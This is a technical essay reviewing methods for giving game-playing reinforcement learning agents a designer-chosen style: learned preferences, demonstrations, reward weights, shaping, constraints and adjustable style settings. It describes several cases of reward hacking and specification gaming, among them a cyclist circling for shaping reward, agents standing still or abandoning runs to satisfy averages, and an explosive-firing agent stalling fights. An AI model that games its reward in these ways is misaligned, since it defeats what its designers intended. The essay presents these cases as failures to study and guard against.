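When training is split into stages, the reward model may forget what it learned from the demonstrations once it starts learning from comparisons. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) introduces LEOPARD, a method that uses all the input throughout training. The demonstrations are "mixed" in that they can be good or bad, and LEOPARD ranks the good ones above everything the agent does and the bad ones below it. The person can also rank the demonstrations against each other, and each comparison adds another small ranking.

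The formula works like the one for rankings. For every item, the model predicts the probability of choosing it from a set of that item and everything ranked below it. Suppose the designer gives a good demonstration by steering the navigation agent through the middle, and a deliberately bad one by steering it along the wall. The reward model scores the good demonstration 2, two of the agent's own runs 1 and 0, and the bad demonstration −1. The good demonstration has a 64% chance of being chosen from all four. The agent's runs have 88% and 73% chances of being chosen over the bad demonstration. Training raises all three probabilities, but it doesn't order the agent's two runs because nobody has compared them.

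Brown and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks, using comparisons from a program and demonstrations from trained agents. On all four, it beat the usual sequence of training on demonstrations and then on comparisons. On Half Cheetah, a running robot, its final score was 5,650, compared with 1,540 for the usual sequence. The usual sequence also did worse than training on demonstrations alone, though the demonstrations-only training used twice as many demonstrations. This fits the idea that later training can erase what the demonstrations taught.

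Using more kinds of input did not always improve LEOPARD's final scores (higher is better). The amounts were scaled so that mixing kinds of input did not increase the total.

| Input | Half Cheetah | Cliff Walking | Lunar Lander | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 4,960 | −252 | −163 | 1,510 |
| Good demonstrations | 5,020 | 580 | −34 | 3,000 |
| Comparisons and good demonstrations | 5,650 | 670 | −140 | 2,630 |
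| Good and bad demonstrations | 2,870 | 883 | −169 | 754 |
| All three | 3,640 | 514 | −120 | 1,580 |

The scores varied widely between training runs, so small differences mean little. Comparisons with good demonstrations ranked first or second on three tasks and close to second on the fourth. Bad demonstrations helped only in Cliff Walking, where one mistake is heavily penalized. A designer might therefore record a bad run to rule out a specific fault, such as scraping, but not routinely.

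Ranking demonstrations above the agent's behaviour also becomes wrong once the agent outperforms them, as in Enduro. Even before then, the ranking may add little. In *DIP-RL*, Novoseller, Goecks and colleagues (2023) learned a reward for chopping trees in Minecraft entirely from such automatic preferences, and the agent performed competitively with other methods. But they report that an earlier team used a similar reward in a Minecraft competition and found that it did not significantly improve the agent.

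### Adding hand-written rules

The winner of that competition, the 2021 MineRL BASALT challenge, used much less learning. Entrants had to build agents for four Minecraft tasks: finding a cave, making a beautiful waterfall, penning animals and building a house in the style of a village. Each task came with a written description and 40 to 80 human demonstrations, but no reward.

*Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering to Solve Hierarchical Tasks* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021) describes the winning entry, which also won the prize for the most human-like agent. People labelled 81,888 images with 13 categories such as "inside a cave", "facing a wall" and "nothing relevant". A network learned to recognise these situations, and hand-written rules used its output to choose the agent's next behaviour, whereas most state annotations are used as rewards. The agent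 learned to move around by cloning the demonstrations, while engineers scripted harder parts such as building the pen.

The team then asked seven people to judge a total of 268 pairs of videos and turned their answers into ratings similar to those used in chess.

| Agent | Best at the task | Most human-like |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning alone | 20.3 | 20.1 |
| Rules, with random exploration | 24.2 | 26.0 |
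| Rules, with cloned movement | 25.5 | 26.9 |
| Human players | 32.6 | 36.4 |

The agent that learned only from people looked the least human. The team thinks this is because it got stuck in water and behind obstacles, while the other agents had a rule for escaping from water. Each rating is uncertain by one to two points, so the small advantage of cloned movement over random exploration could be chance. On the house-building task, cloned movement did slightly worse.

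This suggests writing rules for anything that is easy to state and using learning only for the rest. For example, a rule could make a guard stop in every doorway, and demonstrations could teach it how to walk between them. *CoRe* (Ni, Lu and Cai, 2026) divides a reward in the same way. A vision-language model writes and revises an explicit part, and a second part, learned from comparisons of videos, covers what the first misses. This method outperformed existing ones on ten simulated robot tasks.

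### A plan for the agent that scrapes along the walls

The table applies these results to the navigation agent, on a map with four starting points. Nobody has tested the plan as a whole. The 50 comparisons come from the Microsoft prototype, and the selection of the best 20% comes from the *Bleeding Edge* experiment. The other quantities are estimates.

| Step | What the designer does | Items | Time | When to move on |
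|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Check the range | Looks at the agent's routes, drawn as lines on the map | 40 runs, 10 from each start | 2 minutes | Some routes from every start pass through the middle: go to step 3. Otherwise go to step 2. |
| 2. Demonstrate | Steers the agent through the middle | 12 runs, 3 from each start | 3 minutes, plus retakes | After cloning, 40 new runs include a central route from every start, and at least 36 reach the goal. |
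| 3. Select | Picks the best runs for the agent to imitate | 8 runs, 2 from each start | 2 minutes | About 3 in 10 new runs from every start take a central route. |
| 4. Compare | Chooses between clips, with retraining after every 10 pairs | 50 pairs | 4 to 16 minutes | At least 7 pairs out of 10 are "even" because both clips look right. |
| 5. Annotate | Marks the start and end of any remaining scrapes | 10 clips | 8 minutes | After retraining, 20 new runs need no marks. |

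The first three steps are meant to make the comparisons informative. A pair is most informative about the central route when exactly one of its clips shows it. If 1% of runs take that route, only about one of 50 random pairs will meet this condition. At 10%, nine pairs will, and at 30%, 21 will. The original Microsoft agent must have varied enough, since 50 comparisons were sufficient without any demonstrations. A designer in that position could skip step 2.

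Ten runs from each starting point are a rough check. If the agent takes the central route in 20% of runs from some point, there is about a one in nine chance that none of the ten runs will show it. The designer would then record three unnecessary demonstrations, which takes less than a minute. Omitting demonstrations that are needed wastes more time, because the designer then spends a whole round of training comparing clips that all lack the style.

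In step 2, the three runs from each starting point should differ in speed, and one should begin with the agent already touching a wall. In step 3, the designer picks the best two runs from each starting point. Picking the best eight overall could leave out a starting point and recreate the problem with the right-hand pad.

Both clips of a pair in step 4 should start from the same point. If the designer answers "even" because both clips are bad, the agent's range of behavior is still too narrow, and the next step is another demonstration rather than another ten pairs.

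Annotation comes last because comparisons are inefficient for rare faults. If the agent now scrapes one corner in 5% of its runs, only about one random pair in ten will contain exactly one clip with the scrape. A designer can instead search the recordings for contact with a wall and mark the exact moments. Twenty clean runs afterwards don't prove that the fault has gone, since an agent with the same 5% fault rate would pass this test about a third of the time. For a fault this rare, 60 clean runs would be a safer standard, and a program can check for contact without the designer watching.

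The designer's work takes roughly half an hour in total. A single round of reinforcement learning can take hours, so three minutes of demonstrating are worthwhile if they save even one round.

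## Adding the style without losing the task

Each time that plan retrains the agent, the algorithm adds the learned style reward to the task reward, and somebody has to decide how much each should count. The usual formula is

total reward = A × style reward + B × task reward.

Only the ratio of A to B affects which behaviour is best, so B can stay at 1. As with the hand-written wall penalty, A has no visible effect if it is too small, and it can send the agent to the spot farthest from the walls if it is too large.

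There may be no usable value between the two. Suppose the agent loses one point per second and earns a style reward equal to its distance from the nearest wall in metres, also every second. A run ends at the goal or after 60 seconds. Ignoring discounting and the walk to the farthest spot, the invented totals are:

| Behaviour | Time | Average distance | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrapes along the walls | 10 s | 0.2 m | 2A − 10 |
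| Takes the central route | 13 s | 0.8 m | 10.4A − 13 |
| Stands at the farthest spot | 60 s | 3 m | 180A − 60 |

Scraping is best when A is below 0.28, and standing still is best when A is above that. The central route beats scraping only when A exceeds 0.36, so it is never the best option. The style reward accumulates for as long as the run lasts, so when A is above 0.28 the agent gains most by never finishing.

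Good weights also get harder to find as the designer adds requirements. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, measured this in a navigation task at Ubisoft's La Forge research lab. They tried seven penalty weights for each requirement, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward. When the agent only had to look at a marker 90% of the time, it met that requirement with all seven weights, and with many of them it was also good at reaching the goal. When it also had to stay out of lava 99% of the time, only 2 of the 49 combinations produced a good agent that met both requirements. With a third requirement, not to run out of energy, none of the 343 combinations did. At three hours per run, running all 343 in sequence would take about six weeks.

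The problem remains when a language model writes the reward. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports that most of the generated reward functions are weighted sums and that later rounds mainly adjust the weights.

### Paying for changes in style

Microsoft's first remedy was potential-based reward shaping, a technique from 1999 for adding a reward without changing which behaviour is best. The technique addressed a problem where agents collected extra rewards by going in circles. In a well-known case from 1998, researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles around the starting point.

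Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) illustrate the fault with a short track. The cyclist loses 1 point for each move and gains a bonus of 3 for each move towards the goal. A step forward and a step back then add 2 − 1 = 1 point, so the cyclist can keep gaining points by going back and forth forever. If the step back also takes away the bonus of 3, the two steps together lose 2 points, the same as without any bonus.

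Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, generalised this bookkeeping. An engineer gives every state s a score Φ(s), called its potential. When the agent moves from s to the next state s′, it receives the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. They proved that this reward never changes which policies are best. Apart from rescaling the reward, no other form of addition is safe in every environment.

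To apply this to style, the engineer uses the style reward as the potential. Suppose γ is 0.9 and both routes start in a state with a style score of 0.5. The central route then passes through states scoring 1.0 and 0.8, the scraping route passes through two states scoring 0.1 each, and the goal scores 0.

| Step | Central route | Scraping route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 × 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.40 | 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.41 |
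| 2 | 0.9 × 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.28 | 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 = −0.01 |
| 3 | 0.9 × 0 − 0.8 = −0.80 | 0.9 × 0 − 0.1 = −0.10 |
| Discounted sum | 0.40 − 0.252 − 0.648 = −0.50 | −0.41 − 0.009 − 0.081 = −0.50 |

The sums are equal because each intermediate score is added once and subtracted once. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that a run of T steps always adds γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state) to the return. If the goal has a score of 0, the amount added to a run that ends there depends only on the starting state, which the agent doesn't choose.

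### Why exact shaping can't impose a style

The same cancellation makes exact shaping useless for a style that lowers task reward. If the central route takes three seconds longer, it remains worse than scraping, no matter how large A is. A style that doesn't lower task reward gets no lasting advantage either, because two routes with equal task returns remain equal after shaping.

Yet Microsoft Research reports that training with shaping was better at both keeping the task reward high and producing the style. Aytemiz and colleagues more cautiously say that shaping "doesn't change resulting agent behavior" but makes that behaviour much easier to reach. Neither account explains why an agent that had learned to scrape would end up on a slower central route.

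One possible reason is that training stopped before the agent found its best policy. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, stresses that the theorem doesn't describe what an agent does while it is still learning. In one experiment the review cites, adding a constant to every potential changed how well shaping worked with neural networks, although in theory it should make no difference. Shaping could therefore have pushed the Microsoft agent towards the style for a while.

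Another possible reason is a missing discount. Microsoft's post describes subtracting the previous step's style reward from the current step's total, and doesn't mention multiplying the current style reward by γ. The extra reward would then be Φ(s′) − Φ(s). The following derivation is not in the post, but it follows from that description:

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′).

The part in square brackets is exact shaping, which does not change the best policy. The rest is the ordinary style reward, multiplied by 1 − γ. In the worked example, removing the discount from the shaping reward raises the central route's sum from −0.50 to −0.33 and the scraping route's from −0.50 to −0.48, so the agent now has a reason to prefer the centre.

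If the goal's potential is 0, this version has the same best policy as the original formula with A reduced to A(1 − γ). With a typical γ of 0.99, a weight of 10 acts like a weight of 0.1. The prototype may have improved because the style had been overwhelming the task and the subtraction cut its weight to a hundredth without removing it. In that case, the guarantee would no longer apply. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) makes this point about its own generated rewards, which also lack the discount correction. Any behaviour that no value of A could produce before would still be impossible.

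The post may simplify what the code did, so this remains a conjecture. There is better evidence that potential-based shaping makes weights easier to choose. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues, 2023) compared it with ordinary reward shaping on a humanoid robot and found that it sped up learning only marginally but was much less sensitive to the scale of the added rewards. That is useful when the rewards are meant to help an agent learn its task, but if a style reward's scale hardly matters, the designer can't strengthen the style by increasing it.

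If the engineer wants exact shaping, a style reward learned from a designer's input needs two further precautions. First, the engineer has to set the potential at the goal to 0, because a reward model may give the goal any score. Second, the shaping has to account for changes in the model after each round of feedback. Bahrpeyma describes an extension of the theorem that allows these changes, provided that each step subtracts the old state's score from when the agent left it and adds the new state's score from when the agent arrives. If the algorithm later reuses stored experience and updates only one of the two scores, they no longer cancel.

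### Setting a limit in seconds

Shaping still required the designer to adjust an arbitrary ratio, so the Microsoft team added an automatic scheduler. The designer sets the lowest acceptable task reward, and the scheduler changes the style weight during training. If the agent loses one point per second, a limit of −15 gives it up to 15 seconds to reach the goal. Aytemiz and colleagues give the example of a racing agent that should finish the level in 30 seconds while driving as recklessly as possible.

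The weight is at its maximum when the agent performs as well as it did at the start, and falls in a straight line to zero at the limit. As a formula,

A = A_max × (current task reward − limit) / (starting task reward − limit).

For an agent that starts at 10 seconds with a limit of 15, the style has its full weight at 10 seconds, half at 12.5 and none at 15. If the agent becomes too slow, only the task reward remains and training speeds it up again.

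Microsoft tested five limits from 150 to 110 on an agent whose task reward started at 150. In each run, the task reward fell to about the limit and stayed there. The lower the limit, the farther the agent kept from the walls on average. With the limit at 150, the agent had no room to lose task reward, and it didn't move away from the walls at all. If shaping was on in these runs, the results are further evidence that the shaping wasn't exact or that training hadn't finished, since exact shaping would leave 150 as the best result at every limit.

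The scheduler lets the designer specify how much time the agent may give up for style, which is easier to picture than a ratio, but the maximum weight is still arbitrary. Suppose the agent keeps giving up time for style until the weight A falls to 0.3. With a maximum of 3, it stops when a tenth of the allowance is left, at 14.5 seconds. With a maximum of 1, it stops at 13.5. An engineer could choose a high maximum and rely mainly on the limit to control how much time the agent gives up, though sudden large changes in reward may make training unstable.

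The same idea works with demonstrations. Wen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Style Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations under Task Optimality*, first trained robots on the task alone to find their best task score. They then trained the robots to maximise a style reward learned from recordings while keeping a chosen share of that score. If a robot later beat its best score, the requirement rose.

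In one experiment, a robot arm had to reach a target efficiently, but its demonstration followed a wavy path. When the arm had to keep 100% of its best score, it ignored the demonstration. At 90% it showed some of the wave, and at 80% it followed the demonstration fully. A fixed weight on style is risky, as an experiment with a humanoid robot showed. The robot's recordings were made on flat ground, and when style made up half of the total reward, it imitated them well but failed on stairs and stepping stones. With the adaptive weight, it could handle both kinds of terrain, and it imitated the recordings better than any fixed-weight robot that could do the task.

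A percentage is easier to apply to a new map than a number of seconds, but it must be used carefully when rewards are negative. If the best possible score is −10, keeping 90% of it means scoring at least −9, which is impossible. For a task measured in time, the designer should instead allow, say, 30% more than the fastest time.

### Stating the behaviour as a constraint

Roy and colleagues instead train agents to maximise the task reward subject to constraints on their behaviour. For each constraint, the designer writes a test that returns 1 when the agent is doing something, such as standing in lava, and 0 when it isn't. The average of these values is the share of time the agent spends doing it, so the designer can set the limit as a percentage.

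Training adjusts the penalty for each behaviour through a number called a Lagrange multiplier, λ. In its basic form, the update is

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (observed share − allowed share)),

where η sets the size of the adjustment. If the agent looks away from a marker 30% of the time, the limit is 10% and η is 0.5, λ rises by 0.1. It goes on rising until the agent complies and falls when the agent does better than required. Wen and colleagues use a multiplier in the same way to protect the task score.

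Roy and colleagues tested the method in a small arena and in a much larger world with buildings, uneven ground and pads that launch the agent into the air. The table lists the limits they set.

| Behaviour | Arena | Large world |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal | At least 99% of runs | At least 80% of runs |
| Looks away from the marker | At most 10% of the time | At most 10% |
| Is off the ground | At most 40% | At most 40% |
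| Stands in lava | At most 1% | At most 0.1% |
| Has too little energy | At most 1% | At most 1% |
| Exceeds the speed limit | At most 1% | Not used |

In the arena, agents given a single behavioural limit obeyed it and reached the goal. When an agent had all five limits at once and no requirement to reach the goal, it obeyed every limit but failed entirely at navigation. It had found a trivial way to comply and couldn't improve at the task without first breaking a limit. This happened even though no style reward encouraged it to stay away from the goal.

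The team solved this by making success a constraint too. While the agent reached the goal too rarely, the multiplier for success also increased the weight of the ordinary task reward, which guided the agent towards the goal step by step. The agent then met all five limits and reached the goal. The same method worked in the large world with four limits, though training took up to 50 million steps, compared with 10 million in the arena.

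Multipliers can cause problems. When the researchers required the agent never to touch the ground, which was impossible, the multiplier grew until the agent's performance collapsed. Scaling all the weights to add up to 1 prevented this. A multiplier can also oscillate, because the agent changes its behaviour in response to each adjustment. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses a related problem. For any fixed behaviour, the mathematically best multiplier jumps from one extreme to the other as the agent crosses the limit. The paper's method smooths out this jump. In its simplest form, it makes the penalty proportional to the violation, much as Microsoft's scheduler makes the style weight proportional to the remaining allowance.

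### An average can hide abandoned runs

A limit on the average doesn't constrain each run. In the example at the start of the section, suppose the designer wants as much style reward as possible with an average time of at most 13 seconds. The central route takes exactly 13 seconds and earns 10.4 style points. An agent that scrapes in 94% of runs and stands at the farthest spot in the other 6% also averages 13 seconds, but earns 12.7 points. This agent is better by the designer's criterion, although it never takes the central route and sometimes doesn't arrive.

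Mixtures like this are known to occur in constrained problems. *ReLOAD* (2023) explains that the best policy under a constraint may have to choose at random, so training on a fixed sum of rewards generally won't find it, even with the best multipliers as weights. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which no weighted sum produces the desired policy, and solves this by letting the agent observe the multipliers and act on them as they change. This solves the mathematical problem, but a designer who wants the same style in every run would still have to reject a random mixture.

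In the example, a separate requirement to reach the goal removes the incentive to stand still. If A is 0.4, the central route scores −8.8, scraping −9.2 and standing still 12. A penalty of 25 points for never reaching the goal lowers the score for standing still to −13, which makes the central route the best of the three. The designer doesn't have to work out the size of the penalty, only require that, say, 99% of runs succeed. A multiplier can then be adjusted until the penalty is large enough to meet that requirement.

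### Choosing a number the designer understands

A designer can reason about seconds, success rates and shares of time, but not about the weight of the style reward relative to the task reward. The same weight can have a different effect after an engineer retrains the reward model, because the new model may give scores on a different scale. A designer who can change the weight after training can learn its effect by watching the agent, but they can understand a limit in seconds before training begins.

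The choice between Microsoft's arrangement and Ubisoft's depends on which requirement is firm. If a guard must reach an alarm within 15 seconds, the designer should limit the time and let training add as much style as will fit. The style may then be too faint for a player to notice, as with the limit of 150. If the guard must look cautious, the designer should instead require that it spend, say, 70% of its time in cover, and let training make it as fast as possible within that limit. The agent may be unable to meet both requirements, in which case the tool should report which one it is missing so that the designer can relax one.

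Ubisoft's percentages have the clearest meaning, but they bring back the problem that led Microsoft to use preferences. Somebody has to write a test for each behaviour by hand, which is easy for "in lava" and hard for "boisterous". Even a good test doesn't measure when the behaviour occurs. An agent may meet a requirement to watch a marker 90% of the time by looking away for one long stretch, when the designer intended brief glances away.

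A network trained on the designer's state annotations could fill part of the gap by replacing the hand-written test. "Boisterous at least 60% of the time" would then be a usable instruction. Nobody in these studies has tried this, and the instruction's meaning would depend on the network's accuracy. If the network wrongly accepts 20% of the moments that lack the style and classifies all the rest correctly, an agent that is boisterous only half the time would appear to meet the 60% requirement. The engineer could measure the error rate on labels kept out of training and correct the limit, but would have to measure it again after retraining the agent, because the error rate may change with the agent's behaviour.

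## Keeping the style adjustable after training

An engineer must choose all these limits and weights before training, so a designer who finds the finished guard slightly too cautious has to wait for another training run. The alternative is to make the style setting an input to the policy. The network receives a number such as "caution 0.6" along with the current state, and is trained on many values of that number. Afterwards, the designer can change the number and see the effect immediately.

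The simpler approach is to train one agent per style. *Stack more levels* (2026) describes a runner, a killer and a collector for a Mario game, which differ only in a hand-written bonus. A designer can pick any of the three, but would have to train a fourth agent to get a runner that also collects a few coins.

Capobianco and colleagues, who work at Sony, trained a single network with the reward

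r(s, a; θ) = r_task(s, a) + θ₁r₁(s, a) + θ₂r₂(s, a) + … + θ_N r_N(s, a).

Each r_i is a hand-written reward for one style, and θ_i is its setting. A positive setting encourages the style, a negative one discourages it, and zero does neither. Each training episode uses new random settings, which the policy receives as input, so it learns to choose different actions in the same state depending on the settings.

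With a single style, θ is the weight A from the wall example. Even with the 25-point penalty for never reaching the goal, the agent would take the central route only when θ is between 0.36 and 0.42. At lower values it would scrape along the walls, and at higher values it would stand still. But the designer can find this narrow range by adjusting θ after training, instead of training a new agent for each value.

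Learning many styles at once could require far more practice, but a program can calculate each hand-written reward for any recorded moment, so one moment can help teach several styles. Whenever Sony's training algorithm reuses a moment, it also calculates the reward under four other randomly chosen style settings and learns from all five versions. A spear attack therefore teaches the agent about the trap-setting style as well, even if only that the attack earns no reward under that style. Without this relabelling, the agent won less often and followed the requested styles less closely.

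In *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel (2026) recalculate rewards in a similar way, but their agent gathers all its experience while pursuing the main reward. Their policies can adjust to related goals without further training, but Capobianco and colleagues report that such policies adjust poorly without it, which is a reason to let the agent practise every style itself.

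### Twenty styles in one agent

Sony's largest test used *Horizon Forbidden West*, a commercial adventure game whose heroine fights animal-like machines. The team wrote 18 style rewards for close combat with a spear, traps, each of six weapons, damage to a machine in each of seven states such as burning or frozen, and the removal of three kinds of machine part. Two more styles came from the settings alone: a default with every style at zero, and one that discourages the Skykiller, the agent's favourite weapon.

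The team trained five agents and ran each one ten times with every combination of 20 styles, 19 machines and three locations, which made 57,000 battles. The style score in the table is the share of the agent's damage that it dealt in the requested way. In the last row, the score is the share of the requested parts that the agent removed.

| Requested style | Style score | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
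| Default | – | 1.00 |
| Melee | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Traps | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| One of six weapons | 0.98 to 1.00 | 0.88 to 0.99 |
| One of seven machine states | 0.41 to 0.85 | 0.94 to 0.99 |
| One of three kinds of part | 0.37 to 0.60 | 0.94 to 0.97 |

Some of the scores are low because of how style is measured. For example, damage counts towards the "burning" style only once the machine is burning, so the attacks that set it alight lower the score. The team also trained specialists on single styles to see how sharing a network affected performance. A specialist in electric shocks had a higher style score than the shared agent (0.56 against 0.41) but won 71% of its fights, compared with the shared agent's 99%. A specialist in removing canisters did worse than the shared agent on both measures. The researchers suggest that training on the other styles gives the shared agent more varied practice.

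The settings stayed fixed during each training fight, but after training a designer can change them at any time, even during a fight. When the team requested a different weapon halfway through a fight, the agent selected it after an average of 3.5 decisions, or 0.7 seconds at five decisions a second. The win rate stayed close to 1.

Requests for two styles at once also worked fairly well, although the agent had almost never trained on such combinations. In 16 pairings of a weapon or trap with a machine state, the requested weapon or trap did the most damage of its group in 15 cases, and the requested state did so in 12. Training with random values for all 18 settings at once gave worse results on single styles, probably because many requests conflicted. Most practice runs therefore had one active style, at a random strength.

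### How hard to press a style

The designer can decide after training how much performance to give up for style. With the melee setting at about 95% of its maximum, the agent won 83% of its fights. In a separate sweep through the range, its win rate fell from nearly 100% to 40% as the style became stronger. The paper doesn't explain why the sweep ended so far below 83%, so a studio should measure how the win rate changes with the setting for its own enemies.

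In the racing game *Gran Turismo 7*, settings for saving fuel and tyres let the agent drive up to 60% longer before a pit stop, but add two to three seconds per lap. Suppose a pit stop takes 40 seconds and tyres normally last 10 laps. Full tyre saving would avoid the stop in a 16-lap race but add 32 to 48 seconds of driving, so it might not save time overall. In a 12-lap race, a milder setting would be enough to avoid the stop. The best setting depends on the race, which is a good reason to keep it adjustable after training.

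A setting can be a distance instead of a weight. For aggressive driving, Sony's designers set two distances, up to two metres lengthwise and one metre sideways. The agent loses reward when it comes closer than that to another car. With a smaller sideways distance, it gained more places and had more collisions. The raw weights in *Horizon* are harder to interpret because their maximum was 0.3 for the Skykiller and 30 for another weapon. A design tool should at least convert such weights to percentages.

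### Removing parts with explosives

The part-removal styles show how a written reward can miss its purpose. The agent earned a reward for each part of the requested kind that it detached or destroyed. It learned to fire the Skykiller's explosives, which often blew off several parts at once. It removed about twice as many parts as in other styles, but the researchers call the strategy crude. When the agent was asked to remove one kind of part, the explosives tended to remove the other kinds as well.

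The size of the reward caused a second problem. One removal counted as much as 1,000 points of damage to such a part, but the weakest machine has only 95 points of health. In 57 of 1,140 fights against this machine, time ran out before either side won. The researchers think the agent was chasing the machine around in search of the perfect shot.

An engineer could reward only detached parts and reduce the bonus, but someone first has to watch the agent and notice the problem. A designer comparing clips could reject the explosions without knowing how the reward defines "removed".

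### Learning a dial from comparisons

The game already records damage and tyre wear, but not how softly a character moves. In *Relative Behavioral Attributes*, Guan, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2022) learn adjustable controls for such qualities from comparisons. People say which clip shows softer movement or longer steps, rather than which they prefer.

In the first stage, a network learns to score how strongly a clip shows each attribute, using a version of the Bradley-Terry model. It needed about 200 labelled clips to learn two attributes. The people who build the agent supply these labels once, and any number of designers can then set the strength of each attribute.

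The second stage uses no further human answers to train a reward model that takes target scores as an input. A program picks a recorded clip, uses its scores as the target and marks the closer of two other clips as preferred. For example, if the target is 6 for softness and 2 for step size, a clip with scores of 5 and 2 is 1 point away, and a clip with scores of 1 and 3 is √(5² + 1²), or 5.1, points away, so the program marks the first as preferred. After many such examples, one reward model covers the whole range of targets.

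The designer then only has to say "softer" or "less soft". If the recorded scores run from 0 to 8, the tool first shows behaviour with a score of 4. If the designer says "softer", it tries 6, and if the designer then says "less soft", it tries 5. Three answers narrow the range to an eighth of its original width.

Guan and colleagues compared this with ordinary clip preferences on 20 random targets per task. The behaviour had to match each target to within roughly a tenth to a fifth of the range.

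| Task | Success with dials | Average answers | Success with preferences | Average answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing lanes | 95% | 4.0 | 100% | 162 |
| Lifting with an arm | 100% | 2.8 | 60% | 160 |
| Moving like a snake | 85% | 4.2 | 5% | – |
| Walking | 100% | 3.8 | 100% | 85 |

The averages cover only successful attempts and leave out the initial labels, so a studio that wants a single style would save much less than the table suggests. The "users" were programs given the exact target. When the required precision was five to ten times finer, the success rate with the dials fell to 55–80%. The method was least reliable near the extremes, such as very soft or very reckless movement, which a designer of exaggerated game characters may well want.

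The dials also adjust the reward rather than a finished policy. After each answer, the program picked the best match from a large set of existing runs. A studio without such a set would have to retrain the agent for every new target or train a policy that takes the scores as an input, an alternative the researchers mention.

*AlignDiff* (Dong, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) removed the need for retraining and tested the idea with real people. One hundred crowd workers compared three-second clips of simulated robots, judging attributes such as speed, stride and "humanness" separately, which gave 4,000 labels per robot. The network that scores these attributes processes a whole clip at once, so it can take timing into account. A diffusion model, a type of network best known for generating images, then plans movements to match the requested strength of each attribute. The designer can also mark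 attributes that don't matter.

To test whether the attributes could be adjusted, the team set one attribute to 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 and asked people to put the three videos in order. Across 424 evaluators, accuracy averaged 85%, ranging from 95% for a one-legged robot to 66% for a humanoid. The one-legged robot had only two attributes, speed and jump height, both of which a program can measure. When a program supplied the labels instead of people, accuracy for that robot fell to 85%. People's judgements may therefore give slightly better control over an attribute than measurements of it, because viewers respond to what they notice.

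These dials needed more labels than Microsoft's 50 choices, but not necessarily thousands. In a test where a program supplied the labels, cutting their number from 10,000 to 2,000 lowered the main score by about 1%, and cutting it to 500 lowered the score by 16%. At five seconds each, 2,000 comparisons would take nearly three hours. Speed is a larger obstacle for games, because the diffusion model is slow to produce each plan and Sony's agent has to act five times a second.

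Dials can also be learned from demonstrations, as in the racing and navigation games of Ahlberg and colleagues. In the navigation game, each dial had a correlation of 0.62 to 0.65 with its own characteristic action, such as jumping, and negative correlations of −0.13 to −0.53 with the other two actions. Turning up one style therefore tended to weaken the others, so a designer who adds jumping may have to turn zigzagging back up.

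### Teaching the agent a missing concept

A designer may want something that none of the adjustable settings covers. *Towards customizable reinforcement learning agents* (Soni, Thakur and colleagues, 2022) presents PRESCA, a system that learns the missing concept. In the paper's example, an agent in a small two-dimensional version of Minecraft has to deliver a ladder, and the user wants it to avoid a storage area that the agent can't yet recognise.

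The user provides one fact, that the agent must be in the storage area to pick up the broken ladder. The program lets the agent wander until it picks up the ladder, and the moment just before that very likely shows the storage area. Short random walks from that point find other likely examples, and randomly chosen moments supply counterexamples. The user answers yes or no to whether each moment shows the storage area, and a network learns from the answers to recognise it. The agent then trains again with a penalty for entering the area, and later users can reuse the concept.

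This took 303 labels, or about 15 minutes at three seconds each. When two unknown concepts lay between the storage area and the nearest known one, it took 382 labels, plus 30 image patches on which the user marked where a concept was visible. Without the patches, it took 689 labels. On all ten maps, the retrained agent delivered the ladder and stayed out of the storage area.

In PRESCA's tests, a program gave the answers, and the tests covered only things to avoid. In a real game, an engineer could detect a storage area from the character's coordinates with a line of code. PRESCA would be more useful for a concept the game doesn't record, such as "cornered". The designer could tell PRESCA that players are usually cornered just before a guard catches them.

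### When to write the measure by hand

The table compares the approaches on the four parts of control.

| Part of control | Hand-written rewards (Capobianco and colleagues) | Learned dials (Guan and colleagues; Dong and colleagues) | Learned concepts (Soni and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for new behaviour | Anything an engineer can measure and the agent can discover | Mostly variations on recorded behaviour | Avoiding a newly named situation |
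| Changing one trait | Very good for weapons, poor for kinds of part | Possible for each named attribute, but less tested for side effects | A penalty for one concept only |
| Predicting the effect | Good for distances, but loopholes can surprise | Familiar words, unreliable near the extremes in Guan and colleagues' tests | Clear, if the network recognises the concept |
| Revising later | Under a second within the trained range, retraining for a new style | No retraining with Dong and colleagues' method, a new search or retraining with the other | Retraining for each new concept |

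A hand-written measure is worth engineering when the game already records the quality the designer cares about and people will adjust that quality often. One formula can also serve many styles. Sony's 18 styles came from five templates, one of which covered all six weapons. Training took about three days on one high-end graphics processor with 100 copies of the game running, though 50 copies did almost as well. That is a lot of computation for one character with a fixed style, but reasonable for a system that lets designers or players choose among 20 styles during play.

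Language models may reduce the work of writing the formulas. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) describes a system that generates reward functions from a user's text and uses a vision-language model's preferences to help choose between the results. Formulas generated this way can still reward unwanted behavior, such as explosions.

Before training on a formula, an engineer can use it to rank clips that the designer has already compared. If its rankings often differ from the designer's, a learned dial is probably the better choice. Agreement is weaker evidence in favour of the formula, because a loophole may appear only in behaviour that none of the clips contain.

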